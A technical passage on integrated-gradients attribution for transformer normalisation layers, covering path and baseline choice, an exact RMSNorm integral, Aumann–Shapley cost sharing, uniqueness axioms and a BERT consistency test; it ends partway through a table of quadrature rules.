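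4. Since δ = v₁ + … + v_K, the product J(x(α))δ is the sum of the products J(x(α))v_k. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the total change equals the sum of the shares.

Step 3 requires a function that is smooth enough. A normalisation layer with ε > 0 is differentiable everywhere, so it meets this requirement. If ε = 0, the path must avoid the origin for RMSNorm, and the centred path must avoid it for LayerNorm.

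Whole networks are less smooth, because functions such as ReLU have corners. The 2017 proof assumed only that the network is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. Another problem arises with max(x, y), which has no partial derivatives on the line x = y, so there is nothing to integrate on a path along that line.

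The corrected proof requires a limit on how fast the output can change (Lipschitz continuity) and a derivative at almost every point of the path itself. LayerNorm meets the first condition because its derivative before the gain is applied is at most 1/√ε, as *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* shows.

### The endpoints fix the total, but the path decides the split

On a curved path from the same baseline to the same endpoint, the shares would still add up to the same total, but individual shares could change because the path would pass through points with different Jacobians.

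Lerma and Lucas show this with the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). For any rising curve between these corners of the unit square, the share of x₁ is the area under the curve and the share of x₂ is the area above it, so the shares always sum to 1. The diagonal gives each variable half, while a curve below it gives x₁ less than half.

Completeness is therefore weak evidence that a method has divided credit correctly. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which attributes the outputs of image models, describes its version of completeness as an accounting property that does not imply the attribution is unique or causally valid.

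An extreme case is *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), which measures how much each layer of a language model adds to the probability of a token. Its path passes through the state of the residual stream after each chosen layer in turn, and the function is the final normalisation followed by the conversion into probabilities. By the fundamental theorem, the integral over each segment equals the probability at its end minus the probability at its start. The default version therefore subtracts each probability from the next without computing any derivatives, and the sum is exact however few points the path uses.

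When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the segment ending at layer 12 received 0.959 of the probability of "capital", and the segment ending at layer 16 received 0.59 of the probability of the second piece of "Hanoi". These shares depend on which layers the researcher includes, since the share of any skipped layer goes to the next included layer.

Derivatives are needed when several contributions arrive in the same segment. Trędowicz and colleagues also take the stream through its actual intermediate states, one block at a time, but they divide each block's effect among the tokens of a video. They average the gradient of the class score over the block's segment, then take the inner product of that average with each token's contribution. The blocks' totals matched the actual changes in the score after normalisation with a median relative error of less than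 one in a million.

### An exact formula for a normalisation layer

Jeong et al. and Trędowicz et al. approximate the integral numerically, but for a single normalisation layer it has an exact solution in terms of square roots and a logarithm.

Take RMSNorm with unit gain, and let q(α) = ‖x(α)‖² + dε. The divisor is then √(q/d), and the Jacobian formula becomes

J(x(α))v = √d · [v/q^(1/2) − x(α)(x(α)·v)/q^(3/2)].

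Since x(α) = x₀ + αδ, the quantity q is a quadratic in α:

q(α) = Aα² + 2Bα + C, with A = ‖δ‖², B = x₀·δ and C = ‖x₀‖² + dε.

The product x(α)(x(α)·v) is also a quadratic in α, with fixed vectors as its coefficients:

x₀(x₀·v) + α[x₀(δ·v) + δ(x₀·v)] + α²δ(δ·v).

The vectors come outside the integral, which leaves four ordinary integrals from 0 to 1:

L = ∫ q^(−1/2) dα, M₀ = ∫ q^(−3/2) dα, M₁ = ∫ α q^(−3/2) dα, M₂ = ∫ α² q^(−3/2) dα.

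In terms of these,

share of v = √d · {L v − M₀(x₀·v)x₀ − M₁[(δ·v)x₀ + (x₀·v)δ] − M₂(δ·v)δ}.

Write D = AC − B², and let q₀ = C and q₁ = A + 2B + C be the values of q at the two ends of the path. The integrals are then:

- L = (1/√A) · ln[(A + B + √(Aq₁)) / (B + √(Aq₀))]
- M₀ = (1/D) · [(A + B)/√q₁ − B/√q₀]
- M₁ = (1/D) · [√q₀ − (B + C)/√q₁]
- M₂ = (L − 2B·M₁ − C·M₀)/A

The second and third come from the antiderivatives (Aα + B)/(D√q) and −(Bα + C)/(D√q). The fourth follows from writing Aα² as q − 2Bα − C.

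The same four numbers are used for every component, so each extra component needs only two inner products, x₀·v and δ·v. As before, LayerNorm requires centred x₀, δ and v, and a learned gain scales each coordinate of the result. Any linear map after the layer, such as the one that produces the logits, can then be applied to the shares.

D is positive whenever ε is positive and δ is not zero. If ε = 0 and the whole path lies on one line through the origin, D is zero, but M₀, M₁ and M₂ are not needed because the share is simply √d·L times the part of v perpendicular to that line. When δ is very short compared with x₀, the formulas subtract nearly equal numbers and lose precision, so a numerical rule is safer.

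Both inner products in the formula are zero for any part of v that is perpendicular to both x₀ and δ, so the formula just multiplies that part by √d·L, the average of one over the divisor. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, most of a typical component could be perpendicular to both. These parts cancel when we add up all the components, because the components sum to δ, which has no such part. They can therefore make individual shares large without affecting the total.

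### The exact split in the running example

For n(x) = x/‖x‖, the factor √d drops out and ε is zero. With x₀ = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 1), the constants are A = 2, B = 1, C = 1 and D = 1, and q rises from 1 to 5. This gives L = 0.6626, M₀ = 0.3416, M₁ = 0.1056 and M₂ = 0.0549.

The attention vector (0, 1) has x₀·v = 0 and δ·v = 1, so its share is

0.6626·(0, 1) − 0.1056·(1, 0) − 0.0549·(1, 1) = (−0.160, 0.608).

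For the MLP vector (1, 0), both inner products are 1, and the same formula gives a share of (0.0549, −0.1605) to four decimal places. Adding the other share, (−0.1605, 0.6077), gives the actual change, (−0.1056, 0.4472).

The MLP receives some attribution, even though adding its vector alone leaves the output unchanged, because the straight path adds the attention vector at the same time. At a fraction α of the way, the stream is (1 + α, α), so attention has already turned it away from the first axis. Adding more of the MLP vector there turns it back. This leaves the stream's second coordinate unchanged but increases the divisor, so the second output coordinate shrinks. The derivative of that output coordinate along the MLP vector is zero at the start, −0.190 at the midpoint and −0.179 at the end, and its average over the path is −0.160.

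Because of the MLP, the second output coordinate reaches only 0.447 instead of 0.707. This loss of 0.260 is a joint effect, since it requires something for attention to contribute and something for the MLP to dilute it with. The straight path charges 0.160 of it to the MLP and takes the remaining 0.099 off attention's share, which falls from 0.707 to 0.608. (The figures differ from 0.260 by rounding.)

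Other routes between the same endpoints divide the joint effect differently:

| Route from (1, 0) to (2, 1) | Attention's share | MLP's share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention first, then MLP | (−0.293, 0.707) | (0.187, −0.260) |
| MLP first, then attention | (−0.106, 0.447) | (0, 0) |
| Average of the two orders | (−0.199, 0.577) | (0.094, −0.130) |
| Straight line | (−0.160, 0.608) | (0.055, −0.160) |

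Every row adds up to the actual change. A researcher who prefers the last row needs some reason other than completeness.

### Cost sharing and the Aumann–Shapley value

Economists had considered the same choice decades earlier, when studying how to divide the cost of a shared project fairly among its users if that cost depends on all their demands. In the best-known solution, the Shapley value, users join one at a time, each is charged the extra cost they add, and each user's charge is averaged over all possible orders. The third row of the table is the Shapley value for two components.

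Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1974, for demands that can grow gradually. All demands rise from zero in the same proportion, and each user pays the marginal cost of its own demand as it grows. Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients is this rule, with the network in place of the cost function. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which attributes the output of networks that act on whole functions, calls the resulting integral the diagonal formula. On the diagonal, every demand has reached the same fraction of its final size.

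*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides each participant into many small pieces, computes the ordinary Shapley value over the pieces, and proves that each participant's total converges to its Aumann–Shapley value as the number of pieces grows. With many pieces, a random order brings in roughly the same fraction of each participant at any stage, so the route stays close to the diagonal. In the running example, the MLP's Shapley share is (0.094, −0.130) with undivided vectors, (0.077, −0.147) with both vectors cut in half, and (0.055, −0.160) in the limit.

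This difference matters for a transformer, where it is often unclear what should count as one component. If a researcher lists the MLP vector as two halves but leaves attention whole, the computation and the straight-line shares stay the same, but attention's Shapley share of the second output coordinate falls from 0.577 to 0.570.

Neither rule is better in every case. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, which is the smaller value throughout the path. The Shapley value gives each variable half. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to the Shapley value is that it takes too much computation for networks with thousands of inputs.

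### The axioms and the dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues went further and argued that reasonable requirements single out the straight line. Besides completeness, they used four axioms:

- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.
- **Dummy.** A variable that never affects the function receives nothing.
- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
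- **Symmetry.** If swapping two variables never changes the function, and both have equal values at the baseline and at the input, they receive equal shares.

The MLP in the running example is not a dummy, because its vector does affect the output once attention has turned the stream.

Implementation invariance excludes several rival methods that pass finite slopes backwards from layer to layer. The chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for finite slopes, so the result can depend on how the network breaks its computation into steps. The equal-division rule of Liang and colleagues, which gave the MLP (0.102, −0.207), has this weakness because it depends on writing n(x) as a product of x and 1/‖x‖. *MambaLIFT* also divides products equally between two factors, and presents this as a Shapley value for each product, not for the whole network.

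The 2017 argument consisted of two claims. The first, based on a theorem from Eric Friedman's 2004 work on cost sharing, was that only path methods, which integrate derivatives along some path, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that the first claim is false. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, and that nobody pays a negative amount. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Nor does a normalisation layer, since increasing the MLP vector in the running example lowers the second output coordinate. Without these assumptions, a method may use a path that doubles back on itself.

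For the function x₁x₂, a path that goes once anticlockwise round the unit square from (0, 0), then right to (1, 0) and up to (1, 1), gives x₁ a share of −1 and x₂ a share of 2. These add up to the actual change of 1, and the method satisfies dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. But raising x₁ never lowers the function on this square, so a negative share makes little sense. No average over paths that only move forwards could produce it. Lundstrom and colleagues found a similar mistake in two later uniqueness claims, from 2020. Each applied a cost-sharing result to methods that can assign negative shares, which the result does not cover.

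Lerma and Lucas had already found a gap in the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when the two variables have equal values at both ends of the path. They constructed a rule that uses the straight line in that case and a curve in most others, and it satisfies the axiom as stated. This disproves uniqueness, although they call the example artificial and see no reason to prefer it.

Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the first part by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no share be negative if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its final value. For continuously differentiable functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods in which no input reverses direction along the path, and these still include the Shapley value.

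Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave several sets of conditions that leave only the straight line:

| Methods considered | Conditions that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry; affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; affine scale invariance; non-decreasing positivity; proportionality |
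| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; dummy; symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLUs) |
| All methods with a baseline, for functions with convergent power series | A fixed rule for products of powers; continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. The path must therefore keep the same shape for every baseline and input, which rules out Lerma and Lucas's example. Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

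Symmetric monotonicity compares an input x of one function with an input y of the same function or another. If, at every point, the first function responds to x at least as strongly as the second responds to y, then x must receive at least as much credit per unit of change as y does.

The last row concerns functions such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the change to x₁, because x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors in the product. The Shapley value attributes half to each variable. The continuity condition extends the integrated gradients rule to other functions through their power series.

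These results apply to a normalisation layer with positive ε, because each of its outputs then has a convergent power series in the components' dials around every point. They make the straight line a principled choice for someone who accepts the conditions, but not the only reasonable one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, noting that in cost sharing no method can satisfy every desirable property.

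The most relevant argument for hidden layers may be the one in *Interpretability*, a short post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A hidden layer has no obvious preferred axes, so attributions should make sense in any set of perpendicular axes. If we rotate the axes until one points exactly along the movement from baseline to endpoint, there is no movement along the others, so that axis should receive all the attribution. *Interpretability* argues that only the straight-line path guarantees this. Its proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same correction as the 2017 argument.

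A commenter on the post rejected completeness, doubting that any sensible method could have that property, and saw no reason to care about derivatives near the baseline. Apollo Research tentatively replied that numbers not constrained by completeness hardly count as attributions.

The disagreement is partly about what the researcher wants to know. Removing the MLP vector from the end of the running example changes the output by (−0.187, 0.260), which is the right effect to use for someone planning to remove it. But the effects of removing each vector separately do not add up to the effect of removing both, so a researcher who wants to divide a known change between the vectors also needs a way to divide their joint effect.

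### Integrated Jacobians and internal layers

Most of this theory concerns a single output. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, extended the method to the internal vectors of a network and called the result the integrated Jacobian. If g maps an input to an internal vector, the i-th input feature receives

jᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

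An input feature's integrated Jacobian is a vector that describes how far, and in which direction, the feature moved the internal representation. To compute it, we divide the path into tiny steps, find the feature's part of each step, and add up those parts. The shares in the running example are integrated Jacobians for components instead of input features.

Each entry of such a vector is the ordinary integrated-gradients attribution for one output coordinate. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that any attribution method for vector outputs that satisfies the Shapley axioms must likewise treat each coordinate independently.

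To get one number per component, researchers can take the dot product of each component's share with the total change and divide by the squared length of that change, as Crabbé and colleagues do. In the running example, this gives 1.37 for attention and −0.37 for the MLP, which sum to 1. Attention's contribution in the direction of the total change was 37% larger than the change itself, and the MLP cancelled the excess.

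Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, reduce the output to a number before integrating instead of afterwards. This number is the distance between the output vector and its value at the baseline, and completeness holds for it. They used the method to measure how tokens in the language model BERT influence one another through its attention and MLP modules. In the running example, it gives attention about 0.63 and the MLP about −0.17 of a total distance of 0.46, nearly the same proportions as the projection. The integrated Jacobian keeps the directional information that the distance discards, so a researcher can still project it onto any logit.

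Attributing to internal parts of a network also requires choosing where the path should be straight. If it is straight at the model's input, the hidden vectors generally follow a curve, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Conductance, an existing method, credits a hidden neuron by integrating along that curve. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the curve can double back, so the kind of path that invalidated the uniqueness proof has a use.

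They tested conductance on ResNet-152, an image classifier, by switching off neurons in order of average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first reduced accuracy much faster than removing neurons at random. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. They attribute this to importance being spread evenly across that layer's neurons.

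If the path were straight in the space of the prompt's embeddings, the components reaching a normalisation layer in a language model would change in size and direction along it, so the formula with a constant v would no longer apply. Each component's share would be the integral of the Jacobian times the component's rate of change at each point, and every point would require running the model up to that layer. A path that is straight in the layer's input avoids those runs, because the model's ordinary forward pass already computes all the vectors that the exact formula needs.

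## Choosing the baseline and the path

Completeness holds for every baseline and path, so it does not help in choosing between them. In a normalisation layer, the choice can greatly change the shares because the derivative grows as the stream vector gets shorter. The zero vector is the most difficult baseline and also one of the most common.

### The zero baseline

Zero looks like a neutral starting point, since it stands for the absence of any input. With x₀ = 0 the path consists of the points αx, and the output of RMSNorm with unit gain is

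f(αx) = αx/√(α²m + ε),

where m = ‖x‖²/d is the mean square of the coordinates of x. Once α²m is much larger than ε, the α in the numerator cancels the α in the divisor, and the output is almost the same as at the endpoint. Nearly the whole change in the output, from zero to full length, therefore happens very close to the start. Differentiating shows how close:

df/dα = x/√(α²m + ε) − α²m·x/(α²m + ε)^(3/2) = xε/(α²m + ε)^(3/2).

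This is the integrand for the total change. It equals x/√ε at α = 0 and falls roughly as 1/α³ once α is well above √(ε/m). For m = 1 and ε = 0.00001, half of the total change accumulates before α = 0.002 and 99% before α = 0.023.

Mehri and colleagues show in their Proposition 5 how this affects a numerical estimate of the integral for LayerNorm without gain or bias, where the same formula holds with the centred vector and its variance. They average the integrand at the n points α = 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. For any fixed n, the resulting attribution tends to zero as ε shrinks, although the true total, x/√(m + ε), hardly depends on ε. As with input times gradient, the attribution vanishes because the path always moves along the stream vector.

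Their sum leaves out α = 0, where the integrand grows without limit as ε shrinks. A rule that includes this point errs in the opposite direction. The table gives the estimates for m = 1 and ε = 0.00001. Simpson's rule, in the last row, weights its three points by 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

| Rule | Values of α | Estimate ÷ true total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, right endpoints | 0.02, 0.04, …, 1 | 0.03 |
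| 50 steps, left endpoints | 0, 0.02, …, 0.98 | 6.4 |
| Simpson's rule | 0, 0.5, 1 | 53 |

With right endpoints, about 1,600 steps would bring the estimate within 10 per cent of the true total.

Proposition 5 concerns the total, and the shares of individual components behave differently. If ε is negligible, J(αx) = J(x)/α, so the n-step sum gives a component v the share

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) · J(x)v.

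For a normalisation layer, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps gives input times gradient at the endpoint, multiplied by about 4.5. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes that integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step is the same as the plain gradient method. For a normalisation layer, adding more steps only rescales that result and leaves the ranking of the components unchanged, until the steps become small enough to resolve the region near zero.

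The exact formula from the previous section avoids the numerical problem, but its shares are hard to interpret. We can split a component v into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it. The integral simply divides the part along x by the final divisor. It multiplies the perpendicular part by

∫₀¹ dα/√(α²m + ε) ≈ ln(2√(m/ε))/√m.

For m = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is 6.4, compared with 1 when dividing by the final divisor. Making ε a hundred times smaller adds another 2.3. As before, the perpendicular parts cancel in the total, so a completeness check does not detect the inflation. In the running example, with the same ratio of m to ε, attention's share of the second output coordinate is 2.40, although no coordinate of a unit vector can exceed 1. The shares of the starting vector and the MLP are −0.97 each. The size of these shares depends on ε, which is in the formula only to prevent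 division by zero.

Results for whole networks are consistent with this analysis but do not isolate the normalisation layers. Mehri and colleagues ran 50-step integrated gradients from a zero baseline on seven vision transformers and measured the gap between the predicted logit and the sum of the attributions on 100 images. The average gap was 6.2, against 8.3 for input times gradient. On the largest CLIP model, integrated gradients had the larger gap, 8.2 against 1.3. They blame numerical instability and cite Proposition 5, but other nonlinear layers also contribute to the gap. If the network adds position vectors after the point where the researcher sets the input to zero, the first normalisation layer also never receives a zero vector.

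Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found that a zero baseline distorted the attribution of a language model's prediction to the words of its prompt. Llama 3.2 had predicted the word "liberal", and the gradient at the actual input pointed to "Columbia" as the decisive word. They scaled all the token embeddings by a factor α, increasing it from zero to one in 20 steps, and averaged the gradients. The average gave most influence to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia". Near α = 0.01, the gradients were large and concentrated on those early tokens. Around the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often ranked highest.

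They attribute this to the "attention sink", the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the first tokens. This tendency dominated when the input was almost blank. Normalisation probably adds to the effect. Llama does not add position vectors to its embeddings, so the input to its first RMSNorm is exactly αx, and that layer's derivative grows as 1/α. The experiment cannot separate the two causes. It also covers only one prompt, and it measures a token's influence by the length of its vector of shares, so positive and negative shares do not cancel. It is good evidence against scaling a whole prompt from zero, but little evidence about paths that start from a realistic state.

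### What different baselines measure

A path that starts from the stream before a block's update avoids most of these difficulties. Jeong and colleagues use this baseline to measure what one block changed, given what earlier blocks had written. The earlier vectors receive no attribution, however much they contribute to the output's value. The path is also usually short. In the video classifiers of Trędowicz and colleagues, the median block moved the stream by 23.8 per cent of the stream's length, so the divisor could change by only about a quarter along the path. The first block moved it by 97 per cent, which could bring the path close to zero if the update pointed in the opposite direction to the stream.

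A mean activation is a suitable baseline for asking what distinguishes this token from an average one. Nguyen starts from the average of the hidden vectors over the sequence. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so a mean baseline can bring back some of the problems that a zero baseline causes in a normalisation layer. For example, the mean of 100 vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, is only a tenth as long as each of them. The mean also may not resemble any state that the model produces. A simple check is to compare its length with the lengths of real activations.

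To find out why a model gave one answer rather than another, a researcher can take the baseline from a contrasting prompt. Each component then contributes the difference between its vectors in the two runs. Liang and colleagues similarly compare a prompt with a version in which some words are masked. A component that writes the same vector on both prompts gets zero attribution, which removes the constant, bias-like contributions that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The method needs two runs with matching token positions, and its results apply only to that pair of prompts.

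The running example shows how much the answers differ. Suppose that on a contrasting prompt attention adds (0, −1), while the starting vector and the MLP vector stay the same. The contrasting stream ends at (2, −1), and the mean of the two streams is (2, 0). The following shares all come from straight paths to the same endpoint, (2, 1), and the first row uses the small ε from above:

| Baseline | Change in output | Starting vector | Attention | MLP |
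|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.935, −0.975) | (−0.975, 2.397) | (0.935, −0.975) |
| Before the block: (1, 0) | (−0.106, 0.447) | – | (−0.160, 0.608) | (0.055, −0.160) |
| Mean of two prompts: (2, 0) | (−0.106, 0.447) | (0, 0) | (−0.106, 0.447) | (0, 0) |
| Contrasting prompt: (2, −1) | (0, 0.894) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.894) | (0, 0) |

The change in output is the same in the second and third rows because the baselines (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same direction, but the shares differ. In the second row, the MLP vector is part of the change in input, and it reduces the effect of what attention adds. In the third row, the baseline already includes the MLP vector, so attention receives the full attribution.

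Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, argue against relying on any single baseline, whether zero, random or mean. One of their objections is that a baseline which looks neutral to people may not have the near-zero score that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. That recommendation is hard to follow for normalisation layers because, without gain and bias, the output has length √d everywhere except very near the origin. The only input with an output of zero is the origin itself, where the derivative is largest. The recommendation is easier to follow for a single logit, because any baseline whose normalised vector is perpendicular to the logit's direction gives a score of zero.

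They also object that several baselines may qualify equally well, and give the example of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. This ambiguity is harmless with only one variable, because all three baselines give the same attribution. In the running example, however, the rows for (1, 0) and (2, 0) have equal outputs at the baseline but different shares, so the choice affects the result.

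Their remedy is to average over many baselines. They build each one by setting a random selection of features to their actual values and leaving the rest at a default, then run integrated gradients from there. A feature that already has its actual value receives nothing from that baseline, so the averaged shares do not add up to the change from the original default. They accept this because they are interested in the relative sizes of the shares, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to divide a known change.

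### Joint paths and one-at-a-time paths

Even with the baseline fixed at (1, 0), attention's share depends on the path. In the second output coordinate, the share is 0.707 if we add attention's vector before the MLP's, 0.447 if we add it after, 0.608 on the straight path, and 0.577 for the average of the two orders.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) prove in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that the straight path and the average over all orders give identical attributions for any function that is a sum of single-variable terms and products of two variables. With two components, a one-at-a-time route and the straight path enclose a triangle. The attributions they give a component differ by the integral over that triangle of the mixed derivative, which is the rate at which one component's effect changes as the other grows. The two orders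 lie on opposite sides of the straight path, so if the mixed derivative is constant, their differences from it cancel in the average.

A normalisation layer does not meet this condition. For the second output coordinate in the running example, the mixed derivative is −1 at the start, −0.25 after adding only the MLP vector, and +0.18 after adding only attention. Attention's share is therefore 0.160 lower on the MLP-first route than on the straight path, but 0.099 higher on the attention-first route, so averaging the two orders does not recover the straight-path share.

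Liu, Chen and colleagues regard the straight path as a shortcut that can make individual attributions inaccurate, but this follows only if the Shapley value is the correct target. Ward and colleagues argue for the straight path because the alternatives can pass through regions with no training data. They trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points with two strongly correlated features, so the data lay along a diagonal. Changing one feature at a time moves the input off the diagonal and into those regions.

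Ward and colleagues retrained the classifier with 25, 100 and 200 extra points scattered across the whole area, but still explained points on the diagonal relative to the original data. Without extra points, both methods gave the features nearly equal credit. With 100, the average over orders gave one feature more than twice as much credit as the other at some points, and with 200, up to six times as much. The straight-path attributions changed far less. They designed the example to bring out this difference, and it involves neither a neural network nor a normalisation layer. The concern still applies, because attributions should not depend heavily on a model's behaviour in states that never occur.

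They do not conclude that the straight path is always better. One-at-a-time steps make sense when a partial step has no meaning, such as adding half a player to a sports team. They also suggest choosing a path that follows the likely transitions when a researcher knows them. For a transformer, an obvious candidate is the order in which it computes its components.

### Following the network's own order

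In a sequential block, attention writes to the stream before the MLP does, so the state (1, 1) occurs when the model runs, and the MLP receives a normalised copy of it. The state (2, 0) on the reverse-order path never occurs, and neither do the intermediate points of the straight path. The objection that one-at-a-time paths visit unrealistic states is therefore much weaker for the network's own order than for an average over all orders. The network's order also reflects the MLP's dependence on attention, because the MLP computes its vector from a stream that already contains attention's output.

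Following this order takes little extra computation. The block-by-block paths of Trędowicz and colleagues use only vectors stored from one run of the model.

The argument against the sequential rule is that the normalisation layer receives only the sum, (2, 1), and would give the same output if the two vectors were added in the opposite order. The rule still assigns the whole joint effect to whichever component comes later. In the running example, it attributes the full loss of 0.260 in the second output coordinate to the MLP, compared with 0.160 on the straight path. Across many layers, the rule holds a late block responsible for diluting everything written before it, and an early block only for diluting what came before that block, so some of the difference between their scores reflects their position in the network.

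Many components also have no order. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) describes how the Pythia models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, with both reading the same state and both outputs added to the stream. Putting attention first on the path would be arbitrary in such a model. It would also make a comparison with a sequential model harder to interpret, because differences in the scores could come from the path rule instead of the components. The heads within an attention block run in parallel in either design.

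A compromise, used by Jeong and colleagues, is to follow the blocks in order and take a straight path within each one. This treats sequential and parallel transformers the same way, but in a sequential model it leaves out the actual state between attention and the MLP.

The order matters less when the changes are smaller. In the running example, with both vectors at full size, the gap between the two orders is 43 per cent of attention's straight-path share of the second output coordinate. If both vectors are a tenth as long, the gap is about 9 per cent. The order within a typical block will therefore often matter little, but a single path that spans the whole model can give very different results from one that visits each layer.

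### A test of baselines inside BERT

Suzuki and colleagues tested whether attributions for the parts of a layer agree with an attribution for the whole layer, and how much that agreement depends on the baseline. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text. BERT applies LayerNorm after each addition to the residual stream, so every layer has two LayerNorms on its main path.

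For each output token, which they call the target, they computed the shares of all the input tokens in two ways. The direct way applied integrated gradients to the layer as a whole. The composed way took three steps:

1. For each head, divide the change in the head's output among the input tokens, and scale the shares to sum to 1.
2. Divide the change in the layer's output among the 12 heads, carrying it through both LayerNorms and the MLP, and scale these shares to sum to 1.
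3. Multiply each token's share of a head by that head's share of the output, and add up the products over the heads.

They approximated each integral with 32 right-endpoint steps. Each integral measured the distance between the output and its value at the baseline. This distance has no derivative at the baseline, so the right-endpoint rule is convenient because it avoids α = 0.

Suzuki and colleagues compared two main baselines for attention. One was zero, and the other gave every token the target's own vector, so that the shares show what the other tokens add to the target. With the second baseline, the target's vector does not change along the path, so its own share is zero. They therefore also tried versions that estimate the missing share from either the zero-baseline result or the attention weights.

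In the second step, from heads to output, the head outputs started either at zero or at the values that attention produces at the start of its own path. Using those values, called the "inherited" baseline, keeps the two steps consistent. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* describes extending this idea to a whole model, where the input baseline determines all the others.

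The measure of disagreement was the Euclidean distance between the two sets of token shares, averaged over sentences, layers and target tokens. The table shows the closest match for each whole-layer baseline:

| Baseline for the whole layer | Best baseline for attention | Best baseline for the heads | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Target's vector, own share estimated | Zero | 0.769 |
| Target's vector | Target's vector | Zero | 0.214 |
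| Target's vector, own share estimated | Target's vector, own share estimated | Zero | 0.784 |

Moving 15 percentage points of credit from one token to another would produce a distance of 0.21, and moving 54 points would produce 0.76. So even the best combinations disagree noticeably, and two of the three disagree badly.

Suzuki and colleagues warn that the distances are comparable only within a row's own whole-layer baseline. The residual connection probably explains much of the difference between rows. In the composed calculation, a token can affect the output only through the attention heads, because the second step holds the residual vector fixed. The whole-layer calculation also includes the direct route, which carries the target's own vector forward. When the baseline is the target's vector, the target's own share is zero in both calculations, so this mismatch disappears. Adding back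 an estimate of that share raises the distance to 0.784, as we would expect if the residual connection is the cause.

Replacing the zero baseline for the heads with the inherited one changed the distance by at most about 0.001. The zero vector fails as a baseline for a single normalisation layer, but in this step the residual vector stays at full size, so the LayerNorm does not receive a zero vector when the head outputs are zero. The whole-layer calculation with a zero baseline shrinks the residual vector, leaving only the contribution of learned biases at the start of the path. Its 32 right-endpoint steps could therefore miss part of the integral and add numerical error to any real disagreement.

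The study covers one older model. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that straight paths may pass through unrealistic states and that there are other possible ways to estimate the target's own share. Both calculations rely on integrated gradients, so agreement between them would not show that either was correct. Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the whole-layer shares for one sentence about a company's falling profits. Neighbouring tokens dominated in the first layer, related phrases further away became important around layer 4, and the shares were spread more evenly from layer 9 onwards. The paper does not quantify this pattern, and the plot uses the zero baseline, for which even the best composed attributions were at a distance of 0.769.

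## Computing the integral with a few evaluations

Once the baseline and the path are fixed, the remaining step is to average the derivative along the path. For a single normalisation layer, the exact formula gives this average. In other cases, a researcher can estimate it by quadrature, which takes a weighted average of the derivative at a few chosen values of α, called nodes. With three evaluations in the running example, the error can be as large as 34 per cent or as small as 0.06 per cent, depending on the nodes and weights.

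### Six rules with three nodes

For the total change in the running example, we multiply the Jacobian at (1 + α, α) by the whole step (1, 1). This gives the integrand

g(α) = (−α, 1 + α)/q^(3/2), with q = 2α² + 2α + 1.

Its average over the path must equal the actual change, (−0.106, 0.447).

Left, right and midpoint sums divide the path into equal steps and treat the integrand as constant within each step, using its value at the start, end or middle. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring values with straight lines, so the two ends of the path get half the weight of the other nodes. Simpson's rule fits a parabola through the ends and the middle. Gauss–Legendre quadrature places and weights the nodes so that it is exact for polynomials of the highest possible degree.

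| Rule | Nodes (α) | Weights | Estimated change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sum | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 each | (−0.081, 0.601) | 34% |
| Right sum | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 each | (−0.111, 0.327) | 26% |
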